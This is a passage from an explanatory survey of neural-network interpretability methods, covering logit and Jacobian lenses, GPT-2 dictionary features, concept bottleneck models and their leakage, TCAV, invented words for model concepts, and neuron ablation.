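Suppose a model has three tokens, with the rows (2, 1) for "cat", (1, 1) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "tea".

| Vector | Score of "cat" | Score of "dog" | Score of "tea" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| (1, 5) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
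| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The vector (1, 5) makes "tea" the least likely token despite giving it a score of 5, because the other tokens score higher. A token's score can also rise while its probability falls. If the model has no preference and a neuron adds (1, 0), the score for "dog" rises by 1, but its probability drops from 33% to 24% because the score for "cat" rises by 2.

The method also returns words for every vector, even if no token describes what the vector represents. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a random vector's scores follow a bell curve, the top token will typically score more than four standard deviations above the average. A direction that only represents a count would also have ten top-scoring tokens, and a person reading them would probably look for what they have in common.

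### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist applied the output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers. This technique is now called the logit lens (a logit is a token's score before softmax). It can work because what a middle layer adds to the residual stream may stay unchanged until the end of the model.

The logit lens works much better in late layers than in early ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested it on a prompt that led the model from Mars to the colour red. In the upper layers the lens gave "Mars" and then "red", but below layer 58, on their 0-to-100 scale of depth, it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

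Such fragments don't show that the earlier layers contain nothing relevant. In the three-token model, suppose an early layer stores information about cats along (0, 1), and later layers turn that vector into (1, 0). Projecting (0, 1) gives every token a score of 1, so the lens shows no preference, even though the model ends up favouring "cat". To read the early layer correctly, a researcher has to account for what the later layers do to the vector.

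The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, made up of a linear map and a constant vector, so that the projection matches the model's final prediction. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, it predicted the output best at every depth, but that makes it less useful for finding intermediate steps. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the layers, the linear map changed almost nothing, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant. Since the constant is the same for every text, the words the tuned lens gives in those layers reveal almost nothing about the particular vector.

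### Neurons as lists of words

Researchers can project a neuron as well as a whole layer. If W is the output matrix, and neuron i in an MLP block has the activation aᵢ and the fixed output vector vᵢ, then the block's direct contribution to the token scores is

W(Σ aᵢvᵢ) = Σ aᵢ(Wvᵢ)

Every neuron therefore has a fixed list of token scores, Wvᵢ, and its activation scales those scores. A negative activation reverses their signs. In 2021 and 2022, Geva and colleagues read the neurons of feed-forward (MLP) blocks this way and described them as "promoting concepts in the vocabulary space". In 2022, Dar and colleagues also projected the model's weight matrices into the vocabulary space, so a researcher can label parts of a model without running any text through it.

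People have to judge whether a neuron's top tokens form a concept, so a count of neurons with coherent lists is hard to interpret unless the same judges also read lists from random vectors, mixed in with the neurons' lists. The equation also covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers may use vᵢ as well, and its effect through them may be quite different.

Projection only gives evidence about the words a neuron raises, so even a coherent list leaves open how the neuron relates to the concept C. The neuron might respond to C, raise the probability of the word "C", or hold C, meaning that it carries information about C that later layers use. A neuron can do one of these without the others. For example, a neuron might fire on "San" and raise the probability of "Francisco". Similarly, a model that has to say how many legs a spider has must hold "spider" for a while, but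 it should then say "eight".

### GPT-2's features for "clean"

Neuronpedia lists several dictionary features of GPT-2 Small related to the word "clean". The three in the table come from one SAE, trained on the residual stream after the first two of the model's twelve layers. A language model wrote the descriptions.

| Feature | Description | Tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1028 | references to cleanliness and cleanliness-related concepts | "liness", "clean", "cleaner" |
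| 4741 | references to the act of cleaning | "cleaner", "cleaning", "cleaners" |
| 9731 | instances of the word "clean" or its variations | "veland", "arest", "lean" |

Feature 1028 gives its highest score, 1.10, to "liness", the fragment that turns "clean" into "cleanliness". We would expect this from a feature that responds to "clean" and helps to complete a longer word. But "clean" scores almost as high, at 1.06, and "liness" also comes seventh on Neuronpedia's list for feature 4741. The projections alone wouldn't justify calling one feature "cleanliness" and the other "cleaning". The pattern is clearer in another SAE, where Neuronpedia's list for one feature includes "liness", "se", "room" and "ups", all of which can follow "clean".

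The description of feature 9731 is probably wrong. The output words that Neuronpedia lists for it include "veland", "arest", "arer" and "mson", which complete "Cleveland", "clearest", "clearer" and "Clemson". The feature seems more likely to fire on the fragment "cle" than on the word "clean". Looking at texts that activate it would settle the question.

A high score can also reflect the word the model has just read. Neuronpedia lists a feature in the vectors entering GPT-2's first layer that gives "clean" a score of 3.66. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, so a direction that records "the current token is *clean*" also gives "clean" a high score. This doesn't mean that the model is about to write "clean" again, since all twelve layers have yet to act on the vector. Neuronpedia also lists a feature that favours "disinfect" and "cleaning" in the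 vectors with only one layer left to pass through, where the projection is a better guide to what the model will write.

### Describing a feature by its inputs or its outputs

Machine-written descriptions of a feature usually summarise the texts that activate it most. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who wants to steer a model needs a description of what the feature does to the output. They proposed two methods for writing such descriptions and tested each description against the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs. Combining their two methods with the usual one consistently gave the best results on both tests.

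They also observed that output-based descriptions are often more abstract than input-based ones, and that the two can have a meaning together that neither has alone. For example, "fires on *clean*" and "raises *liness*" together suggest a feature for completing "cleanliness". Llama 3.1 8B's "John" neuron also made sense only in light of its output.

Combining the descriptions still doesn't settle whether the feature represents a concept. A feature that fires on "clean" and raises the probability of "liness" might only store a common spelling. To find out whether the model uses the feature as information about cleanliness, a researcher would have to change the feature in a task where no form of the word "clean" fits as an answer, such as choosing which of two kitchens is safer to cook in.

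### English in the middle layers

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues found that projecting a multilingual model's middle layers onto its vocabulary can yield English words while the model processes text in another language. The projection can only return tokens, so it would return words in some language even if the model's internal representation belonged to none. The English words therefore don't establish that the model translates the text into English, thinks in English and translates the result back.

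The lens could show an English word even when the middle-layer vector contains nothing specific to English. Suppose a direction **m** represents the meaning "big" in all languages. Suppose also that the output row for the English word "big" contains 3 parts of **m**, the row for the Chinese word 大 contains 2, and each row has a language-specific part perpendicular to **m**. If the middle layer contains only **m**, "big" scores 3 and 大 scores 2, so the lens shows "big". A model trained mostly on English text might well have output rows like these.

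Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Their own lens, which corrects for the later layers, showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). They conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in these layers.

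The experiment shows that the model uses those directions, but it doesn't rule out a language-neutral representation. If the direction for "big" is mostly **m**, replacing it also replaces the shared meaning, so the Chinese answer should change whether or not the model relies on English. Replacing "big" with its French equivalent, "grand", would be a better test. The Chinese answer should get worse if the model relies on something specifically English, and stay the same if it relies on the shared meaning. The lens also showed the word "Chinese", which fits both a model that stores the meaning and the output language separately and a model that translates from English.

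### Word form and word sense

An English word can have several meanings, and it can share a meaning with a Chinese word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured whether neurons follow words or meanings. They took 407 ambiguous words from sentences in which people had marked each word's intended sense, and compared MLP neuron activations on pairs of words in context.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
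|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion weights, neuron activations were more similar for one word used in two senses, such as "bank", than for synonyms. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for words with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. If neurons mainly followed meaning, the synonyms should have been more similar. A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" may therefore be detecting the word itself, in which case researchers would be mistaken to count it as evidence of superposition.

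Part of this result may come from Ait Hou and Hwa's choice to record activations at the ambiguous word itself, since seven of the nine models read from left to right. In "the bank of the river", such a model reaches "bank" before any word reveals which sense is meant, so its activations there can hardly reflect the meaning. The other two models see the whole sentence, and their reliance on word form fell more steeply with depth than that of the left-to-right models.

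The effect may also come from the model's input encoding. Ait Hou and Hwa express the gap between the two middle conditions as a share of the whole range:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

The terms are average similarities, so R is above zero when word form matters more than meaning. R was between 0.71 and 0.88 in the token encodings, before any layer had acted on them. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers. Ait Hou and Hwa say this comparison shows that the effect isn't simply inherited from the encodings, but by their own rule R would have to be higher in the layers than in the encodings. The fall in GPT-2 looks more like a fading trace of the input word.

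Dictionary features showed the same insensitivity to meaning. Of the features active on ambiguous words, 18–36% responded about equally to both senses, depending on the layer and model. An SAE for GPT-2 with four times as many features had nearly the same share. These features can't detect one sense of "bank", but that doesn't mean they all detect words. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example, feature 5132, didn't distinguish between the senses of 232 words, from "church" to "kick", and it fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but a feature that fires on almost half of all inputs doesn't identify a particular word or meaning.

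Some neurons do separate the senses. A probe using only the neurons that differed strongly between senses identified the right one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for random neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa then fixed neurons in GPT-2 at their average values and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text.

| Neurons fixed | Change on texts with sense A | Change on texts with sense B |
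|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Indifferent to sense | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for sense B clearly mattered for sense B, but the evidence for sense A is weaker, because fixing random neurons changed the result on sense A texts by a slightly larger amount, in the opposite direction. So for at least some words, GPT-2 uses neurons that distinguish two meanings, even though a projection would give both the same name.

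### Verbalizable representations

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, use "verbalizable" for representations that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. They look for these with a new lens. A logit lens skips the layers between an intermediate vector and the output. The new lens replaces them with their average effect, calculated as

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

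The derivative, a matrix called a Jacobian, describes how a small change in the intermediate vector h changes the final residual stream. J is the average of this matrix over a thousand short texts, including effects on the current position and all later ones. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, projects Jh instead of h. In the three-token model, J would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens would correctly show "cat".

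Like the tuned lens, the J-lens corrects each layer with a linear map. But the J-lens measures what a change in the vector would cause, while the tuned lens is trained to predict what usually follows. Through most of the network, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, but it was better at finding intermediate steps that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when a model had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly".

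Each token has its own J-lens direction. The J-space consists of the vectors made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

### Testing whether the model uses the words

To test whether a model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one for another while the model ran. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered "6". On 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

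If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", the swap would be weaker evidence than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared it with swapping the answers directly. The spider swap took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model was still using "spider" to work out the number of legs.

They also built concept directions from average activations, without using the lens. They split each direction into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, then swapped each part separately.

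| What the swap was meant to change | Share of the direction inside the J-space | Success with the inside part | Success with the outside part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item the model says it is thinking of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| The unspoken step in a two-step question | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The shares are fractions of variance. The result for the model's output follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output. The two-step questions are a stronger test, since the swapped word isn't the answer. The 28% for the part outside the J-space fell to 6% when the experimenters held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of that part's effect seems to pass through the J-space later.

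If a direction stands for a concept in general, a swap should also work across different questions. Swapping one country for another changed answers about capitals, languages and continents as intended in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps never worked at normal strength for relations between numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or store them along directions that don't match their tokens.

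### What lies outside the J-space

Most of a model's activity falls outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. One experiment shows that the rest can keep a model writing in the language of a passage. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

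The lens showed "Spanish" during both tasks, but only the question about the author depended on it. So a word can appear in the lens without affecting the current task, and the model can hold information about the language in a form that the lens doesn't show. A researcher who overlooked this might remove "Spanish" from the J-space, see the model continue in fluent Spanish, and conclude that it didn't use a concept of Spanish.

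Most dictionary features also lie outside the J-space. After excluding features that mainly produce the next token, Gurnee and colleagues found at most about 15% of an SAE's features inside it. They judged this by how sharply a feature's scores peak on a few tokens, which is more informative than the top tokens alone. A feature for numerical limits peaked sharply on "limit" and its equivalents in other languages. A feature for the variable in a loop that counts down had almost no peak, and its top words were unrelated to loops.

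Some concepts may seem to be absent only because their names are longer than one token. The lens has a direction for each token, so it could show "photosynthesis" only as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built directions for about 12,700 whole words from the model's activations just before each word. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. However, these directions sometimes skip intermediate steps and show the answer, as the tuned lens does, and the researchers still had to choose the words in advance.

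The averaging also means that the lens could miss a direction the model uses constantly, if the direction's effect depends on the context. Suppose a direction raises "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, perhaps because it reverses the answer to whatever question comes before it. Its average effect on "yes" is zero, although it matters every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours "coherent" features, directions along which a small disturbance grows strongly and in a consistent way. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes information available throughout the brain. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on that comparison, and the lens's limitation doesn't depend on it.

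## Lists of words used as lists of concepts

A vocabulary projection returns whichever tokens score highest. Researchers can also choose a list of words or phrases in advance and have a model score each one, then compute its answer from those scores alone. Such an explanation is easy to read, but a score doesn't always measure the concept its word or phrase names.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks with two stages:

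ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is a list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the answer. The first stage, g, learns from examples that people have annotated with the concepts. The second stage, f, receives only g's output. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

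The best bird model chose the wrong species for 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck models predicted the attributes well, with an average F1 score of 0.92, while linear probes on the ordinary network reached 0.77.

The bird attributes describe whole species rather than individual photographs. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network could match these labels by recognising a crow and outputting the attributes assigned to crows, without using the wings. Its "black wings" score would be correct even for a crow whose wings are hidden. The x-ray annotations don't have this problem, because they describe each knee separately.

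### Scoring a list with CLIP

Because annotating thousands of pictures is expensive, in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write the list of concepts and CLIP score how well each phrase matched each image. For each class, they asked GPT-3 for its most important features, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program removed long phrases, near copies of class names or of other phrases, and phrases that never scored highly on the training images. They then trained a linear layer on an existing image network so that each output rose and fell with CLIP's scores for one phrase. A final linear layer turned these outputs into class scores, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

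Their ImageNet model used 4,505 phrases and classified 72% of images correctly, compared with 76% for the original network. It misclassified a photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. The model had scored the photograph 2.70 for "a hat", where 0 is the average over the training images. The table shows how such a score leads to a class. Everything in it except the first phrase and its score is invented.

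| Phrase | Score for the photograph | Weight for "poke bonnet" | Weight for "strainer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hat | 2.70 | 0.8 | 0 |
| a rounded shape | 1.20 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| a wire mesh | 1.50 | 0 | 0.7 |
| a handle | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 2.18 for "poke bonnet" and 1.61 for "strainer", so the model answers "poke bonnet". If a person changes the score for "a hat" to 0, the total for "poke bonnet" falls to 0.02 and "strainer" has the higher total. The same correction to the real model changed its answer to "strainer".

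The correction confirms that the answer depended on this score, but not that the score is about hats. If the score responds to anything dome-shaped, 2.70 may be the right value for a strainer, and the score is misnamed.

LaBo, another method from 2023, also has a language model write phrases for each class. It then selects phrases that distinguish the classes well and differ from one another. SpLiCE, from 2024, describes an image without assigning it to a class. It rebuilds CLIP's vector for the image as a sparse, nonnegative mixture of CLIP's vectors for common words. A picture of a beach might get weights of 0.4 for "sand", 0.3 for "sea" and 0.1 for "towel". SpLiCE resembles an SAE with a dictionary fixed in advance, so every entry already has a name. The description omits any part of the image's vector that these words can't rebuild.

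### Invisible concepts and near-synonyms

CLIP gives every phrase a score for a picture, even if nothing in the picture could show whether the phrase is true. Suppose a list for birds includes "migrates in winter". A photograph of a swallow may score highly because captions for such photographs sometimes mention migration. The explanation is then circular, since the model has to recognise the swallow to give the phrase a high score, and that score then counts as evidence that the bird is a swallow.

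One remedy is to keep only concepts that an object detector can locate in the image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) objects that this excludes contextual and abstract concepts, which can be important for understanding a scene. The objection is fair, but a concept that a detector can't locate still needs some evidence other than a high CLIP score.

CLIP may also score near-synonyms differently. Suppose its vectors for two phrases have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. If an image with a vector of length 1 scores 0.30 on the first phrase, its score on the second could geometrically be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69, though real images won't cover this whole range. A penalty for using many words can also lead a model to use "sofa" and ignore "couch" because "sofa" predicts the classes slightly better, which doesn't show that the model distinguishes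 sofas from couches.

### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concept it is named after. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose crows and ravens have identical values for every attribute on a list, including black wings. A classifier given the true values and equal numbers of each bird could do no better than 50% accuracy. But if the "black wings" score is always 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens, the final layer can separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.9.

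*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy with the true concepts, 0)

which is 50 percentage points in this example. If Λ is above zero, the model must be getting information from somewhere other than the concepts' true values. But Λ can be zero even when there is leakage, because a model that predicts most concepts badly may stay below the limit despite the extra information.

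Leakage also explains why correcting a model's concepts can make its answers worse. Changing both wing scores to their true value of 1 removes the difference that the final layer relied on, and accuracy falls to 50%. Koh and colleagues found that replacing predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error of an x-ray model whose training gave little weight to predicting the concepts.

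One solution is to train the second stage only on true concept values, so it cannot learn from extra information in the scores. The bird model trained this way had an error of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% when the two stages were trained together. Some of the four-point difference may come from leakage, though training the stages together also lets the second adapt to the first's mistakes.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model whose scores for "athletic performance" fell into separate groups early in training, according to the class it predicted, although it still detected the concept poorly. Later in training, a loss term that penalises leakage reduced this separation, and detection improved. Some separation is legitimate because athletic performance is more common in some classes than in others. The clearest sign of leakage would be scores that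 differ between classes among inputs with the same true value for the concept.

### Why random words can work

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept list for 100 ImageNet classes with random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw", and then with terms from Roman law. Bottleneck models using either list still classified more than 85% of images correctly.

Suppose an image network produces two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless concepts have the scores

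c₁ = a₁ + a₂

c₂ = a₁ − a₂

A classifier can calculate a₁ as (c₁ + c₂)/2 and a₂ as (c₁ − c₂)/2, whatever the scores are named. If all the layers are linear, the whole model is a linear classifier on the original activations.

Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. That claim is slightly too strong for a label-free model, whose final layer can combine only a few dozen concepts per class and so can't produce every linear classifier. But their experiment suggests that this restriction hardly affects accuracy.

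Oikarinen and colleagues used up to several thousand phrases, but it may be possible to recover the activations from far fewer scores than there are activations. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove that if the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a suitable classifier can recover them exactly from m or more random scores. If a network has 2,000 activations that vary in only 100 independent ways, 100 random concepts could be enough.

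Tapli and colleagues propose adding a ReLU to the part of the model that computes the concept scores, so that its layers no longer reduce to one linear step. This may not solve the whole problem, because they train that part to reproduce the scores that a model such as CLIP gives each phrase, and those scores are linear functions of CLIP's image vector. If the phrases are numerous and varied enough, the final layer could recover that vector from the scores, whatever the phrases mean.

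Roth and colleagues ran a different experiment with random words in 2023, called WaffleCLIP. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a hen". Earlier researchers had improved its accuracy by adding descriptions from a language model, such as "which has two legs". Roth and colleagues instead added random words and characters, averaged over several versions of each caption, and got similar accuracy.

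This suggests that much of the earlier improvement didn't come from what the descriptions meant. Every caption still contained the word "hen", so the result doesn't show that random words can identify a hen. It also doesn't show that CLIP ignores meaningful descriptions. The random strings that Tapli and colleagues used had no class names beside them, but the final layer learned from labelled training images which scores went with which class. Both experiments show that accuracy is poor evidence that a model uses the words' meanings, but neither shows that meaningful words are useless as concepts.

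### Testing whether scores match their names

A better test compares the scores with the true concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its predictions are as close as possible to the true concepts on the images the model will classify. They use photographs as well as artificial images, for which the true concepts are known.

Mistakes in machine-made labels matter more when they are systematic. Suppose a labelling program mislabels a random 10% of photographs for "clouds". The average label is then 0.9 where there are clouds and 0.1 where there are none, so a model can still learn the difference. But if the program applies the label "clouds" to every photograph that shows sky, the model will learn a score for sky under the name "clouds", and more photographs labelled the same way won't correct this. Labels from CLIP can easily contain such errors, because the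 captions it was trained on often mention the same things together.

Some tests of correction are less convincing. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, and a text classifier uses it to choose the class. The experimenters took images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added the correct class's top-ranked concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on all three datasets, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on a flower dataset.

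But choosing the concept required knowing the correct class, so adding it was partly a hint about the answer. If the classifier had learned to associate a nonsense word with roses, adding that word to the caption of a rose would help too. A more informative test would have people who don't know the class correct only what they can see in the picture.

### Concept activation vectors

With a concept activation vector, the list consists of folders of example pictures. The method TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, works as follows:

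1. A researcher collects pictures of the concept and a set of random pictures.
2. The researcher trains a linear probe to separate the two sets at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction in which the probe becomes more confident that the concept is present.
3. For each picture x of a class, a program calculates S(x) = ∇h(x) · v, where ∇h(x) describes how the score for the class responds to small changes in the activations.
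4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

The word "basketball" only names the folder of example pictures. Suppose a layer has one activation for seamed balls and another for orange things. If every basketball in the folder is orange, all the examples have activations (1, 1). If the random pictures have (0, 0), the vector is (0.71, 0.71), an equal mix of ball and orange.

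Suppose the network's score for "tangerine" rises by 2 for each unit of orange and doesn't depend on balls. Then ∇h is (0, 2), and S is 1.41 for every picture of a tangerine. The TCAV score is 100%, as if the concept of a basketball always helped the network recognise tangerines.

Adding grey basketballs to the folder and pumpkins to the other pictures would change the vector to (1, 0) and the TCAV score to zero. Researchers usually check a TCAV result by repeating the test with different random pictures, but this wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each repetition would use the same orange basketballs.

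Some bottleneck models use such vectors for their concepts, which lets them learn from an annotated collection such as Broden instead of pictures from their own task. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known result to limit the error this can cause:

error on the task ≤ error on the example pictures + ½d + other terms

Here d measures how easily a classifier can tell the two collections apart. The vector learned from the folder of orange basketballs could have almost no error on those pictures, but grey basketballs in the task would increase d. A large d doesn't prove that the vector is wrong, since the collections might differ only in lighting. The other terms are small only if a single rule identifies the concept in both collections.

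### New words for a model's concepts

A model may also track things that no word on the list names, such as the texture that predicts sweaters in Freiesleben's example. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for the concepts that people and models don't share. Its example is chess, where researchers extracted strategies from AlphaZero that were new to people and taught them to four top grandmasters. A new word would give people a short way to refer to such a strategy and combine it with other words. New words might also reduce confirmation bias. If researchers called Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron a detector of "sentiment-M", the name would remind them that what the neuron detects may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

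Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's input vector. Each training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and the new word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred response more likely. The model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

- They trained a new version of "ensure" on requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length limits in their test with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one.
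- Another word asked for varied responses. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.
- A third word, "good-M", stood for Gemma's own idea of a good answer. Gemma gave responses that were "extremely good-M" an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and those that were "extremely not good-M" an average of 3.2.

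The first two words teach a human concept to the model. Only "good-M" goes in the other direction, and comparing it with the ordinary word "good" would show whether the new word adds anything. The method also has the same weakness as a folder of basketballs. If all the preferred long answers are also formal, the new word may mean "formal" as much as "long".

Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections. One is that the concepts of models and humans will converge as models improve. They reply that models with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack. Another is that a complete map of a model's mechanisms would be better, but they point out that a complete map of a worm's nervous system hasn't been enough to understand the worm. The most serious is that existing words are sufficient if one uses enough of them. They accept that it may be possible to describe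 any concept at length, but argue that this would be as inconvenient as describing a house every time instead of saying "house".

A later study gives some support to this objection. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. They then asked the model what each word meant, had another model summarise the replies, and put this English description in place of the word. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour and the descriptions 83%. But these were already human concepts, so it isn't surprising that English could describe them.

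Single English words did much worse, and near-synonyms often had different effects. For a word that meant "single-sentence", the model suggested the synonyms "statement" and "declaration", which produced 86% and 51% of the change. It also suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and another model, Gemini, also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. People asked for "a lack answer" might also write less, so a test with people would be useful. Still, the example shows that a familiar word can have an unexpected effect on a model.

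They also tried a new word for a concept without an ordinary name: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With this word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. However, a new word for "short" produced such answers 72% of the time, so much of the effect might be due to brevity. Adding the "likely" word to a request for more numbers raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% without making short answers more common. The "likely" word therefore seems to capture something besides length, but people still can't tell from the word what that is.

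### In defence of word lists

A researcher who uses a word list states in advance which concepts they are testing. If the list includes "bone spur", a radiologist can check the score for that term against the x-ray and show if it is wrong. A label is harder to refute if someone chose it after seeing a unit's top examples, because they chose it to fit those examples.

People can also use the list to correct a model. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted x-ray features with the true values, the model's typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The true values came from existing annotations of individual knees, so this improvement is better evidence than the one from adding a concept of the correct class to a caption. But a doctor correcting the model might make mistakes.

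Named concepts sometimes make a model more robust too. In another experiment, each bird species appeared against one type of background during training and a different type during testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test photographs, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50%. Birds of several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the background was a less reliable clue to the attribute than to the species.

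These advantages depend on choosing the right list, because a doctor can't correct a concept that nobody thought to include. Peng and colleagues contrast bottleneck models with SAEs, which don't require anyone to know beforehand which concepts will be useful. Koh and colleagues suggest letting some information bypass the concepts when a list is incomplete. But then correcting "bone spur" may not remove the effect of the model's original judgement, because the same information can reach the answer through the bypass.

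## What happens when a neuron or feature is changed

Correcting a score in a concept bottleneck shows whether the model's answer depends on that score. Researchers test neurons and dictionary features similarly, by changing one and observing the output. In ablation they set its activation to zero or a neutral value, and in steering they increase its activation or add its direction to the model's activations.

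Both methods test whether later computation responds to the unit. Silencing a unit may change nothing even though the network uses it, as with the two redundant dog units. When silencing does cause damage, missing information may not be the reason. If a neuron's activation normally stays between 4 and 6, setting it to zero creates a state that no input produces, and that state may cause the damage. Forcing a unit to a strongly positive or negative value, such as −1 for the sentiment neuron, doesn't show what the model would lose without the unit.

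### Whether selective neurons matter more

Image classifiers do not always depend heavily on neurons that respond mainly to one class, though one might expect them to if such a neuron were the network's concept of that class. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, silenced units in several image classifiers and compared the loss of accuracy with each unit's selectivity for a class. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

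Most units had little effect when removed alone. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses these experiments, adds that networks that generalise well tolerate ablation much better than networks that have memorised their training data. We should therefore expect removing one unit from a network that generalises well to reduce performance only slightly, whatever its units represent.

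Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a selective unit's importance. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 40 percentage points and has no effect on the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 points. Removing a different unit might lower accuracy on every class, and therefore overall, by 0.5 points. The second unit then looks more than ten times as important, although the first may be essential for recognising its class.

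Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the loss for each class separately. Some units mattered a lot for particular classes, and most units contributed mainly to a subset of classes. They also removed random directions, obtained by rotating the layer as in network dissection's rotation test. The units were more specialised than the random directions, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy.

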